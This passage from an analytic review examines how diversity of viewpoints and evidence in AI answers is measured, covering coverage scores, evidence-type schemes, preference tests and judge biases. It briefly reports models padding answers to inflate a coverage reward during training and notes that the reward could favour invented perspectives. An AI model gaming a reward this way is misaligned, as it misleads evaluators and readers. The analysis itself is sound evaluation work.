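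Even one person can noticeably change a coverage score. Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrate their method with a climate question on which groups of 49, 3 and 8 people held different views. o4-mini satisfies only the largest group, which gives it a coverage of 0.33 and a weighted coverage of 0.82. The full results list a fourth group, which, judging from the scores, was a single person. Including that person lowers coverage to 0.25 but weighted coverage only to 0.80. Weighting makes the score more stable, but it also means that leaving out a small group barely lowers the score, and coverage is meant to detect such omissions. It is therefore best to report both scores, along with the size of each group.

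Longer answers have an advantage because they have room for more viewpoints. If each viewpoint takes a sentence and the list has ten, a three-sentence answer can't score above 0.3. Validity doesn't correct for this, since all ten viewpoints may be real. A reader who wanted a short answer might still prefer the three most common views. Comparisons of coverage should therefore use answers of similar length, or at least report their lengths.

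### Coverage as a training reward

These weaknesses matter more when a model learns to maximise coverage. Fu and colleagues trained four small models, with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The models had to list their perspectives and then summarise them in ordinary prose. The reward was

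$$R = 1.5 \times \text{coverage} + 0.3 \times \text{uniqueness} + \text{format}.$$

Coverage is the share of perspectives on a reference list that match one in the answer. Uniqueness is the share of perspectives left in the answer after merging near-duplicates. The format term adds up to 0.2 for following the required layout, but it loses 0.2 if the answer contains near-duplicates, and it can't fall below zero. Suppose the reference list has five perspectives, and an answer gives six, of which four match the list and two are near-duplicates of each other. Coverage is 0.8 and uniqueness is 5/6. The near-duplicates cancel any reward for format, so the total is 1.2 + 0.25 + 0 = 1.45. (In training, the first two terms rose in steps, so the actual values would differ slightly.)

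An embedding model, trained further for this task, matched the perspectives in the answer to those on the list. Each perspective could be matched only once. One three-billion-parameter model scored 54.6 on a later test of coverage with this rule and 39.4 without it.

The uniqueness term discouraged padding. Without it, answers kept getting longer during training, and Fu and colleagues conclude that the model was padding them to raise coverage. Length levelled off when the term was included, and coverage stayed about the same. Giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage lowered the test score from 54.6 to 43.7.

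The table compares the trained models with the original versions, which were explicitly instructed to give several perspectives. The first test uses software to score, from 0 to 100, how well an answer implies the perspectives on held-out reference lists. The second is the adjusted OvertonBench with predicted ratings.

| | Reference lists, instructed | Reference lists, trained | OvertonBench, instructed | OvertonBench, trained |
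|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |

Training raised scores by 72% to 115% on the reference lists, but by only 8% to 27% on OvertonBench. The trained Qwen3 8B beat GPT-5.4 on the reference lists, by 47.2 to 39.2, but not on OvertonBench, where GPT-5.4 scored 0.441. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the pattern suggests that much of the gain came from learning what these lists tend to contain. A language model wrote the lists and people then reviewed them, so matching the lists is weaker evidence that an answer represents people's views than ratings from people who hold those views.

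The reward also has no term for validity. In the example above, adding a seventh perspective that nobody holds would leave coverage at 0.8 and raise uniqueness from 5/6 to 6/7, so the reward would rise slightly. Fu and colleagues did not find models earning high rewards through badly formatted answers, but that check would not detect invented perspectives in a well-formatted answer. Penalizing perspectives that match nothing on the list would discourage invention, but it would also penalize real viewpoints missing from the list.

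## Coverage of evidence types

Two answers can cover the same viewpoints but give very different evidence for them. Suppose both report that a hotel is noisy. One adds that 40 of 100 reviewers complained about the noise, and the other adds that one guest lay awake until three in the morning. The count shows only how common the problem is, and the story shows only how bad it can get. An answer with neither gives the reader no evidence for the complaint.

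Lippi and Torroni (2015), in *Argumentation Mining*, distinguish opinion mining, which is meant to find out what people think, from argument mining, which is meant to find out why. Several of the categories that researchers use for evidence come from argument mining.

### Four schemes and one answer

Rinott, Dankin and colleagues developed software that finds evidence for a given claim, as part of an IBM project on computer-assisted debate (*Show Me Your Evidence*, 2015). They took three types of evidence from older textbooks: study, expert and anecdotal. Hansen and Hershcovich added two more types, fact and normative, after a first look at the tweets in their dataset (*A Dataset of Sustainable Diet Arguments on Twitter*, 2022).

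Chowdhury, Hristidis and colleagues (2026) use two other schemes in *Comparing the Subjective Opinions and Justifications of LLMs and Web Search Engines*. One is Aristotle's division of persuasion into logos, ethos and pathos. The other, which they credit to Lippi and Torroni, divides justifications into epistemic, practical and moral ones. The table compares these schemes with the one in the Opinion-Aware RAG study.

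| Scheme | Categories |
|---|---|
| Opinion-Aware RAG | *Personal*: first-hand experience. *Anecdotal*: heard from others. *Data*: specific statistics. |
| Argument mining | *Study*: results of a quantitative analysis. *Expert*: testimony from a person or body with known expertise. *Anecdotal*: an episode involving particular people, or a particular place or time. *Fact*: information with no clear source, whether true or not. *Normative*: a belief or value the author holds. |
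| Aristotle | *Logos*: logic, facts, and cause and effect. *Ethos*: credibility or authority. *Pathos*: emotion or shared values. |
| Justifications | *Epistemic*: what is true. *Practical*: actions and their consequences. *Moral*: values and principles. |

The same word can mean different things in different schemes. In the first scheme, "anecdotal" covers only what a guest heard from somebody else. Her account of her own sleepless night is therefore "personal" in that scheme, but "anecdotal" in the second.

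To see how much the choice of scheme matters, take this short answer about the hotel: "Of 100 reviewers, 40 complain of noise. One lay awake until three, crying from exhaustion. Another says a friend had to change rooms." Coverage is the same measure as for viewpoints, with types of evidence as the categories:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{types that appear at least once}}{\text{types in the scheme}}.$$

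| | 40 of 100 complain | One lay awake, crying | A friend changed rooms | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion-Aware RAG | Data | Personal | Anecdotal | 3/3 |
| Argument mining | Study | Anecdotal | Anecdotal | 2/5 |
| Aristotle | Logos | Pathos | Logos | 2/3 |
| Justifications | Epistemic | Epistemic | Epistemic | 1/3 |

The answer gets a perfect score under one scheme and the lowest score a supported answer can get under another. Some of these labels are debatable, and definitions can vary even within a scheme. Chowdhury and colleagues define ethos by authority, expertise and reputation, while *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) also counts personal experience. Under the second definition, the sleepless guest would count as ethos as well as pathos, which would raise the score under Aristotle's scheme from 2/3 to 3/3.

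The choice of scheme can also reverse the ranking of two answers. A second answer might read: "An acoustics engineer calls the rooms too loud for sleep. Guests with early meetings should stay elsewhere. Charging full price for such a room is wrong." It contains an epistemic, a practical and a moral justification, so it scores 3/3, while the first answer scored 1/3. Opinion-Aware RAG has no category for experts, advice or values, so none of these sentences fits its definitions well. Under that scheme, the second answer would score 0 and the first 3/3.

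The types of evidence available depend on the source. In the Wikipedia articles that Rinott and colleagues used, annotators found 1,896 pieces of expert evidence and 1,018 from studies, but only 382 anecdotes. In the tweets about diets, most of the evidence was normative or anecdotal. Annotators also found the types hard to recognise. Hansen and Hershcovich report an average agreement (kappa) of 0.15 on whether a tweet contained evidence and of which type, compared with 0.63 on whether it supported or opposed a proposal.

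### Almost no gain on the seller forums

Agrawal and colleagues measured evidence-type coverage in the documents retrieved for their 48 forum questions. With 20 documents per question and hybrid search, coverage rose from 44.3% in the plain index to 46.4% in the enriched one, but the change was not significant. With embeddings alone, coverage fell slightly, from 44.3% to 43.8%. Sentiment spread rose 26.8% with hybrid search and 21.4% with embeddings alone, and both gains were highly significant.

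The study describes three evidence types, but its published percentages fit four. Over 48 questions, three types could appear at most 144 times, and no whole number out of 144 gives 44.3% or 46.4%. Four types could appear up to 192 times, and 85 and 89 out of 192 round to these figures. The percentages at every other retrieval depth also fit 192. The labelling model may therefore have used a fourth label, such as "none". In that case, the averages would be 1.77 and 1.85 types per question out of four, instead of 1.33 and 1.39 out of three, and the gain would be one extra type for every twelve questions.

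Even this small gain may come from better relevance. Coverage did not change when the researchers counted only on-topic documents, which suggests that off-topic documents never contributed an evidence type. The enriched index returned more on-topic documents, and a larger set is more likely to include a rare type. The table shows coverage alongside the average number of on-topic documents per question, calculated from the match rates.

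| Documents retrieved | On topic, plain | Coverage, plain | On topic, enriched | Coverage, enriched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 38.0% | 4.9 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 5.0 | 44.3% | 7.1 | 46.4% |
| 40 | 6.8 | 49.5% | 9.8 | 53.1% |
| 60 | 8.0 | 50.5% | 11.4 | 53.6% |

The enriched index has slightly higher coverage in each row, but the plain index has higher coverage when we compare sets with similar numbers of on-topic documents. With about five on-topic documents, the plain index covers 44.3% of types and the enriched index covers 40.1%. With about seven, the figures are 49.5% and 46.4%. This comparison shows that the published gain doesn't indicate a wider range of evidence, but it doesn't prove that enrichment narrows the range, because it relies on averages and mixes different retrieval depths.

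The forums may also limit coverage. Sellers mostly write about their own accounts, so hearsay and statistics could be rare. If 90% of relevant posts were personal, 5% anecdotal and 5% data, five random posts would contain 1.45 types of evidence on average, and seven would contain 1.60. Changing the index would not make the rare types more common, but a search could target them deliberately.

The relative gain in coverage varied a little with the labelling model, from 4.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.9% with Qwen 235B and 9.4% with Mistral Large. All three gains are well below those in sentiment spread with the same models. An index can therefore return a wider range of sentiment without a matching increase in the range of evidence, so neither score is a good substitute for the other.

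### Who wrote the documents

The same formula measures coverage of author groups, such as sellers in different revenue bands. Enrichment lowered this coverage overall but raised it among on-topic documents. The table gives the figures for both.

| | Revenue bands, plain | Revenue bands, enriched | Experience levels, plain | Experience levels, enriched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 documents | 78.3% | 68.1% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
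| On-topic documents only | 42.9% | 47.0% | 40.5% | 53.3% |

Off-topic documents inflate the first row. Suppose a hotel's guests are families, couples, business travellers and people travelling alone. A search for opinions of the breakfast returns five reviews by families, who discuss it, and 15 by the other three groups, who don't mention it. Coverage of the four groups is 100%, but a reader learns only what families think. On the forums, off-topic documents added 35 percentage points to the plain index's coverage of revenue bands and 21 points to the enriched index's.

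Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the enriched index represents sellers better among relevant documents. Of the two gains, only the one for experience levels is marked as highly significant. On the hotel reviews, coverage of author groups among relevant documents rose by 12.5 to 29.4 percentage points.

As with evidence types, the gains on the forums could come just from having about seven on-topic documents per question instead of five. If there were nine equally common revenue bands, a number that roughly fits the plain index's result, five random documents would cover 44% of them on average and seven would cover 56%. The two extra documents alone would raise coverage by 12 points. Measured coverage rose by 4 points for revenue bands and 13 for experience levels. The expected rise is probably smaller than 12 points, because real bands are unlikely to be equally common, but neither result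 is good evidence that the enriched index finds a wider range of relevant authors.

The overall loss of coverage also shrinks as the software fetches more documents. The plain index covered 12 percentage points more of the revenue bands than the other index with 10 documents, but only 1.5 points more with 60, when both covered about 90%.

### Chatbots compared with web pages

The forum results concern documents. Chowdhury and colleagues compared the reasons in model-written answers with those on web pages, using 544 questions on subjects such as free university education and health care reform. Of these, 250 came from a debate dataset called ArguAna and 294 from OpinionQA, in versions that Chen and Choi had prepared for their work on retrieval. The comparison worked as follows:

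1. The researchers submitted each question to Google and Bing and collected up to 100 results from each, nearly 100,000 documents in all.
2. Llama 3.1 8B read each document, quoted a passage that showed the author's final position, and labelled the stance as support, oppose or neutral.
3. The same model reworded each question in four ways, then reversed the meaning of the original and each rewording, which made ten versions.
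4. GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered every version with a stance and a brief justification.
5. Llama sorted the quotations and the justifications under both Aristotle's scheme and the epistemic, practical and moral one. A text could belong to several categories.

The two chatbots overwhelmingly used logos and epistemic justifications. Practical and moral reasons were rare, and ethos and pathos were even rarer. Web pages contained a broader mix under both schemes, and the pattern was the same for both sets of questions. In Danelski (2026), *Filtering out humanity*, an article from the University of California, Riverside, co-author Kevin Esterling makes the stronger claim that people use all three of Aristotle's appeals while the models essentially use only logos.

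The study also compared stances. It scored support as 1, neutral as 0 and opposition as -1, averaged the scores for each question, and correlated the averages across questions.

| | ArguAna | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Bing | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| ChatGPT and Gemini | 0.75–0.76 | 0.75–0.76 |
| A chatbot and a search engine | 0.34–0.40 | 0.41–0.47 |

The chatbots agreed with each other much more than with the web. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the models' stances more balanced, but the models may also have contradicted themselves, which could explain part of the result. The researchers flipped the scores for the reversed questions, so that supporting free university education and denying that it is "not beneficial" would count the same. A model that supported all five original versions and all five reversed ones would get five scores of 1 and five of -1,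 for an average of 0, the same as a model that was neutral every time.

When ChatGPT mainly supported a claim, it often mainly supported the reversed claim too, in more than a third of cases on ArguAna and about a quarter on OpinionQA. Gemini did this much less often. Each answer came with a justification, so ChatGPT must sometimes have argued both for a claim and for its opposite. A justification can therefore appeal to logic or fact without reflecting a stable judgement.

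The instructions may also partly explain the contrast in justifications. The chatbots had to explain their stance briefly, which encourages general reasons. For web pages, Llama had to quote the author's final position, and a conclusion such as "free education is a right" is more likely to be moral than the evidence earlier in the page. A better comparison would extract every reason from both the chatbot answers and the web pages, or ask the chatbots for complete articles.

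The definition of logos is broad too. It includes any reasoning from cause to effect, so a prediction that free tuition would raise employment counts as logos even though it is also a practical justification. One small model assigned all the labels, and the researchers only spot-checked its stance labels and quotations periodically. Errors that favoured one category could affect both sides, but not necessarily equally.

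Chowdhury and colleagues compared the share of justifications in each category. This is fairer in one respect than comparing coverage, because shares don't automatically rise with the number of texts. A hundred web pages have many more chances to include a moral argument than ten short answers do, so they would tend to have higher coverage even if each text drew on the same mix of reasons. However, someone who reads three search results won't see the full mix found in a hundred.

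Both models were small versions that received only a question and no web pages. Many chatbots now search before they answer, and Kirsten, Große Perdekamp and colleagues report in *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* that they differ in how much they rely on what they find. A chatbot that quotes hotel guests or patients could offer more personal experience than one that answers from memory. Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that alignment narrows the range of reasons models give, but they tested no base models, so they can't confirm this.

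### Does an answer need every type?

As with viewpoints, coverage doesn't measure how much space each type gets or whether the evidence is sound. Under the argument-mining scheme, a "fact" doesn't have to be true, and in any scheme an invented statistic could be counted as data unless somebody checked it.

Adding an anecdote to raise coverage can also mislead readers. Suppose 95 of 100 guests slept well. An answer that gives only this figure covers one of the three evidence types in Opinion-Aware RAG. Adding a guest's vivid account of a terrible night would raise coverage from 1/3 to 2/3, but might give readers a less accurate idea of their own chances of sleeping well. Koehler's readers similarly misjudged agreement when they saw individual comments next to exact figures.

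Rinott and colleagues note that a story can have a strong emotional effect and support a claim in a debate, even though nobody could infer the claim from it. In one of their examples, the evidence that performance-enhancing drugs harm athletes includes a study of 320 athletes, a cancer agency's classification of steroids, and the medical history of one Olympic champion. The champion's story shows what the harm might mean for a person, but not how common the harm is or whether the drugs caused it. Hansen and Hershcovich wanted to encourage climate-friendly diets, so they focused on anecdotes and subjective evidence because earlier research had found stories more persuasive. That persuasiveness makes stories risky in an answer that is meant to inform.

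Some questions call for only one type of evidence. Someone who asks what share of guests complained needs a count, and someone who asks what it is like to use the hotel in a wheelchair mainly needs first-hand accounts. Rinott and colleagues did not expect every claim to have every type of evidence, and they expected studies to support factual claims more often than opinions. Coverage also varied by subject. Annotators found expert evidence for 10% of the claims about banning gambling but 95% of those about American responsibility for Mexico's drug wars.

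One remedy is to count only types that are relevant to the question and present in the sources. If the hotel reviews contain first-hand accounts and statistics but no hearsay, an answer with both would score 2/2 instead of 2/3. Training a model on this score would be less likely to teach it to add or invent rumours. But somebody would have to decide which types are relevant, and if the search missed all the statistics, the answer would score higher than it should.

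Evidence types still deserve attention because readers can weigh evidence only if they can see what kind it is. For example, "The hotel is noisy" could rest on a hundred complaints or one. In the Opinion-Aware RAG study, an answer written from the enriched index reports that one seller waited 17 days without a response, and that "multiple sellers" had received help only from moderators. A reader can tell that the delay is one person's experience, but not whether "multiple" means three sellers or thirty.

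This argument supports showing the type of evidence behind each claim, not including every type. A measure based on it would be the share of an answer's claims whose support a reader can identify. An answer based entirely on first-hand accounts could then get full marks if it made this clear. Adding a statistic would improve its score only if the statistic supported a claim that had no visible support before.

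## What a pairwise preference test can show

Scores for coverage or distance can improve without readers noticing any difference. One way to check whether readers notice is a *pairwise preference test*, in which a judge sees two answers to the same question and picks one. Agrawal and colleagues ran such a test with people and concluded that the gains they had measured in the retrieved documents were also noticeable to readers.

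### The human test of Opinion-Aware RAG

The five judges were colleagues of the researchers and took part as part of their normal work. For each of the 48 forum questions, they compared an answer written from the plain index with one written from the enriched index. The researchers randomly assigned the answers to slots A and B, hid which index each came from, and asked only which answer better reflected "a diverse and holistic range of opinions". The judges chose the answer from the enriched index in 38 of the 48 comparisons, or 79.2% (95% confidence interval 65.0% to 89.5%). According to the paper, judges could call a tie, so some of the other ten comparisons may have been ties.

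Agrawal and colleagues don't say how they combined five people's votes into one verdict per question. Even if all five judged every pair without ties and the majority decided, the published win rate would be compatible with very different vote totals. If the enriched index won its 38 comparisons by three votes to two and lost the other ten by five to nothing, it would have received 114 of the 240 votes, fewer than half. If it won its 38 unanimously and lost the others by three to two, it would have received 210.

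### From votes to diversity

To conclude from these votes that the enriched index makes answers more diverse, we have to accept four things:

1. The judges were judging the range of opinions, not how much they liked each answer.
2. An answer that seems more diverse really does give a fuller picture of what sellers think.
3. Nothing else about the enriched answers, such as relevance, length or confidence, won the votes.
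4. Other judges would choose the same way on other topics.

The wording of the question supports the first claim. People asked for an overall preference may reward something other than the quality a researcher cares about. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), people compared revised AI answers with real ones from question-and-answer sites. They preferred the AI answers in 67.4% of the comparisons, but more often judged the real answers to be written by a human. Agrawal and colleagues named the quality they wanted people to judge, so their result is about perceived diversity. But their question combined two qualities, and an answer could seem more "holistic" because it connects its points well, even if it contains no more opinions than the other.

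It's much harder to infer actual diversity from perceived diversity, because the judges saw only the answers, not the documents. Suppose they had compared two of our hotel answers. B has praise and complaints in the right shares, and D adds a complaint about bedbugs. D seems to offer the wider range, but the judges couldn't have known that no guest complained about bedbugs. They also couldn't have known that the guests split 60–40, or that an answer had left out the broken lift.

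The one pair of answers that Agrawal and colleagues print has the same problem. The enriched answer opens with a claim about proportions, that sellers have mixed but generally positive views of moderators. A judge who hasn't read the posts might give the answer credit for this claim whether or not it is true.

The same pair shows how hard it is to tell why a judge prefers one answer. Both answers are about 155 words long, so length can't explain a preference between them. The enriched answer has a wider range, since it includes a suggestion for improving the forum that the plain one lacks. But it is also more confident: it states that only moderators had managed to help some sellers, while the plain answer states that the search results don't show whether moderators resolve problems. A judge could prefer the enriched answer for its range or for its confidence. Relevance may matter too, since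 the enriched index supplied more on-topic documents.

Asking about several qualities separately makes such confusion easier to spot. Thakur and colleagues had language models compare answers on fairness to the range of opinions, on informativeness, and on how well they seemed grounded in real experiences. Under the two definitions of fairness described earlier, the W1 Minimizer's answers won on fairness in 34% and 38% of comparisons, and on informativeness in 44% and 40%. A single vote would have hidden the fact that this method, which was designed to match the split of opinion, won slightly more often for being informative than for being fair.

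The test provides little evidence about other judges and topics. Hiding the labels prevents deliberate favouritism, but the judges were colleagues who knew the project's purpose and might have recognised an answer that begins by summing up sentiment. Nothing suggests that they did, and using outside judges would remove the doubt. The questions covered only four topics, all chosen because opinion on them was divided.

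### How certain is 79.2%?

The published interval matches the exact binomial method, although the paper describes it as a bootstrap. The exact method looks for the lowest and highest true win rates that are still reasonably compatible with 38 wins in 48 comparisons. The lower limit $p_L$ and the upper limit $p_U$ satisfy

$$\sum_{k=38}^{48} \binom{48}{k} p_L^{\,k} (1-p_L)^{48-k} = 0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{38} \binom{48}{k} p_U^{\,k} (1-p_U)^{48-k} = 0.025 .$$

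If its true win rate were 65.0%, the enriched index would win 38 or more comparisons only 2.5% of the time, and if the rate were 89.5%, it would win 38 or fewer equally rarely. If the rate were 50%, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about six times in 100,000.

These calculations assume that the 48 comparisons are independent, but they cover only four topics, with 12 questions on each. Searches for what sellers think about moderators and how they feel about them will return many of the same posts. If the enriched index happens to have better posts about moderators, it may win most of the 12 comparisons on that topic.

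A standard formula estimates how much information is left. With $n$ comparisons, $m$ per topic, and a correlation of $\rho$ between results on the same topic, the effective number of comparisons is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} .$$

Nobody has published $\rho$ for this test. If it were 0.2, the 48 comparisons would carry as much information as 48/3.2 = 15 independent ones. Twelve wins out of 15 is 80%, with an exact 95% interval of 52% to 96%. The enriched index would still be ahead, but the interval would only just exclude 50%.

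We can also resample by topic. We draw four topics at random from the original four, allowing repeats, and calculate the win rate. We repeat this many times, and the interval is the middle 95% of the results. The table shows two hypothetical ways to divide the 38 wins.

| Wins on each topic (out of 12) | Overall win rate | Interval from resampling topics |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 9, 9 | 79.2% | 75% to 83% |
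| 12, 12, 12, 2 | 79.2% | 38% to 100% |

In the uneven case, the win rate depends on how often the weak topic is drawn. A draw that includes it three times gives a win rate of 37.5%, and a draw without it gives 100%. In the even case, the interval is narrower than the exact one. That is too narrow, because four topics can produce only 35 different combinations and tell us little about a fifth. Agrawal and colleagues don't report wins by topic, so we can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

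Thakur and colleagues resampled by topic only for their retrieval results. The W1 Minimizer's average improvement over top-k was 10.9 points on ten hotel topics (interval 8.3 to 13.4) and 5.3 points on four forum topics (interval 0.7 to 10.4). A human test with one question on each of 48 topics would give a much more trustworthy interval without needing more votes than the original test.

### Ties and swapped positions

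When the WARP panel of five language models judged answers written from five documents, the W1 Minimizer won 51 of its 156 comparisons with top-k, lost 8 and tied 97. Its win rate depends on how we count the ties.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 51/59 | 86% |
| Count each as half a win | 99.5/156 | 64% |
| Count them as non-wins | 51/156 | 33% |

The paper's headline figure, 86%, shows that the method rarely made answers worse when the panel saw a difference. The 33% figure shows that the panel didn't prefer the new answer on most questions.

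Many of these ties come from a precaution called *position swapping*. Language models sometimes favour whichever answer comes first, so each judge compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If a judge picked the same answer both times, that answer got its vote; otherwise the vote counted as a tie. A judge that always chose the first answer would therefore tie every pair. An answer won only if at least three of the five judges voted for it.

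Swapping the order of the answers also turns a judge's uncertainty into ties. Suppose a judge has no position bias but picks the better answer only 70% of the time. If its two choices are independent, it picks the better answer twice in 49% of pairs, the worse answer twice in 9%, and one of each in 42%, which become ties. The better answer then wins 49 out of 58 decided comparisons, or 84%. Requiring three out of five such judges to agree would raise this to about 99% if their mistakes were independent. Real judges share some mistakes, so the effect would be smaller, but the 86% in the WARP test is still not the chance that a single reader would prefer the answer.

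The judges' tie rates ranged from 46% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79% for Amazon Nova Pro. Thakur and colleagues read higher rates as a sign of stronger position bias. But the judges could also call a tie outright, and some answers may have been about equally good.

Other studies disagree about how large position bias still is. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models, including two from the WARP panel (Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B). When given two identical answers, the models hardly favoured either position, with vote shares for the first and second answers differing by at most 4 percentage points. But identical answers are easy to call a tie, so the bias could be larger when answers differ slightly. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers, reports that Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4 matched human choices less well after the researchers swapped the answers' positions.

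The results also depend on the choice of judges. When Thakur and colleagues replaced the panel with a single Claude model, again with swapping, the W1 Minimizer won 78 comparisons, lost 21 and tied 57. Its share of all comparisons rose from 33% to 50%, but its share of those that weren't ties fell from 86% to 79%. The table gives the single judge's results for each collection.

| | Wins | Losses | Ties |
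|---|---|---|---|
| Seller forums | 10 | 9 | 17 |
| Hotel reviews | 39 | 4 | 17 |
| Car reviews | 29 | 8 | 23 |

On the forums, the method did no better than chance. The same judge gave the Jensen-Shannon version 73 wins, 28 losses and 55 ties against top-k. The W1 version won 79% of its decided comparisons and the Jensen-Shannon version won 72%, but this difference could easily be due to chance. It is also indirect, since each version was compared only with top-k.

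### More documents, fewer wins

The panel also judged answers written from 10 and 20 documents. The table compares the W1 Minimizer with two other methods. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) penalises similar documents. WassRank OT aims to match the population, as the W1 Minimizer does, but chooses all the documents at once instead of one by one. Each cell gives wins, losses and ties.

| | 5 documents | 10 documents | 20 documents |
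|---|---|---|---|
| W1 Minimizer | 51 / 8 / 97 | 32 / 8 / 116 | 27 / 5 / 124 |
| WassRank OT | 66 / 28 / 62 | 75 / 28 / 53 | 33 / 3 / 120 |
| MMR | 39 / 8 / 109 | 21 / 9 / 126 | 5 / 12 / 139 |
| Random choice | 16 / 36 / 104 | 12 / 40 / 104 | 3 / 26 / 127 |

The share of all comparisons that the W1 Minimizer won fell from 33% to 17% as the number of documents grew, but its share of those with a winner hardly changed (86%, 80% and 84%). Thakur and colleagues suggest that a model with more documents can average out an imbalance among them. If so, careful selection of documents matters most for systems that give the model only a few.

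The two ways of counting give opposite trends for WassRank OT. Thakur and colleagues emphasise that it won 70% of decided comparisons with five documents and 92% with 20. But its wins as a share of all comparisons fell from 42% to 21%, and with 20 documents the panel usually saw no difference. Its share of decided comparisons rose because its losses fell from 28 to 3, proportionally more than its wins did.

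Answers based on randomly selected documents serve as a control. They lost far more often than they won, so the panel could recognise poor evidence at least some of the time. But with five documents, two-thirds of these comparisons ended in ties, which suggests that the test misses many real differences.

Only language models judged the WARP answers. Thakur and colleagues give no specific reason for this, but they describe the whole evaluation as offline and acknowledge that it can't show whether fairer summaries would change users' trust or decisions. They name a controlled test with live users as the next step. Two of the judges usually agreed when both picked a winner, but language models could share a preference that people don't have.

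### Length and style

Judges may also respond to how an answer is presented. In an *arena*, users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the French government's arena, warns that some users may not read both answers carefully and may instead vote based on length, tone or formatting.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from this arena. They estimated how an answer's odds of winning change with each of its features, holding constant the other measured features and the models that wrote the two answers. The table gives the change in odds when the answers differ by one standard deviation in a feature, and what that change would mean for two otherwise evenly matched answers.

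| The answer has more | Change in odds | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |

The first answer won 49.94% of votes, so position made no difference. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

These effects look too small to explain the result of the human test of Opinion-Aware RAG. An answer that leads by one standard deviation on all three features would win about 58% of the time, and a lead of two standard deviations would raise that to about 66%, compared with 79% in the human test. But these figures may not apply to that test, because Arena users vote for the answer they prefer, and length might matter more when people judge which answer shows a wider range of opinions.

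The figures are also associations, so they don't show that style itself wins votes. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that a longer answer may be more complete. This is a particular problem when measuring diversity, because an answer that reports more opinions will usually be longer and use more varied words. Adjusting for these features could remove part of the difference the test is meant to measure.

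Language models can be more sensitive to style than people. Soumik gave the five judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. All five preferred the formatted version, by margins of 10 to 76 percentage points. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

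The judges' preferences about length varied more. When the longer answer only added padding, Llama 3.3 70B favoured it by 44 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter one by 12 points. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all the judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. *LFQA-HP-1M* also found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 sometimes picked the longer answer when people had picked the shorter one.

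*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) describes two further biases, towards answers with citations and towards answers with specific details such as numbers. Both could distort a comparison of opinion summaries. A judge may prefer "forty per cent of guests complained of noise" to "many guests complained of noise" even if the true figure is 10%.

Comparing answers side by side can make such biases worse. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, tested judges on pairs in which one answer looked good but didn't follow the instructions. GPT-4o-mini chose the right answer 68% of the time when it saw both together and 78% when it scored each separately. For the stronger GPT-4o, the gap was only 2 points. On ordinary pairs, side-by-side comparison worked better, and GPT-4o matched human choices 69% of the time, compared with 52% when it scored answers separately. These are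 old models, but the trade-off is relevant to diversity. A judge that sees two summaries together can more easily notice that one lacks a complaint, but is also more easily swayed by the one that looks more thorough.

Researchers can reduce the effect of length on votes by comparing answers of similar length. In a human test of answers about research papers, *RPC-Bench* (2026) compared only the three model answers closest in length for each question. It also randomised their order and hid which model had written them. Agrawal and colleagues randomised positions and hid the source too, so their test mainly lacks a check on length. Publishing the word counts of all 48 pairs would show whether the enriched answers tended to be longer, without a new vote.

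## When preference and measured diversity disagree, and tests that ask readers more

In the Opinion-Aware RAG study, the system that readers voted for also scored as more diverse. In other studies, readers' votes and diversity scores disagree, and it is often hard to tell whether the measure or the readers are wrong.

OvertonBench's coverage scores, which measure how many groups of people feel represented by an answer, can disagree with people's judgments of political neutrality. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared these scores with results from a separate study, in which people saw pairs of answers and judged their political slant, using the seven models and 15 political questions that appeared in both. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted towards the Democrats, and the correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was -0.41. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest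 that a generic centrist answer can seem neutral because it leaves out minority views, while an answer that includes several views may look biased by comparison.

Seven models are too few to establish this pattern. A correlation across seven points has to reach about 0.75 in either direction to be statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval here, calculated by the standard method, runs from -0.89 to 0.50. The published rank correlation implies that the model with higher coverage seemed more slanted in 13 of the 21 pairs of models, so reversing three pairs would change the sign. The comparison also leaves out DeepSeek V3, which had the lowest coverage on these questions. The data are evidence against a very close positive relationship between coverage and neutrality, but they can't show that covering more views makes an answer seem biased.

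### A gain that readers did not notice

Yao had models answer questions in the voices of 20 personas and used embeddings to measure the distance between the opinions. Adding a life story and other personal details to each persona's occupation increased the average distance for five of the seven models, but only by 0.04 or less.

To see whether people noticed, Yao recruited 27 annotators and gave them pairs of answers to 42 questions. Both answers in a pair came from the same model and persona, one generated with only the persona's occupation and the other with the full description. No answer was longer than 325 words, and the lengths within a pair differed by at most 30 words. Two annotators judged each pair without knowing which answer was which. They chose the one that contained "a broader range of substantively different viewpoints" or answered "about the same".

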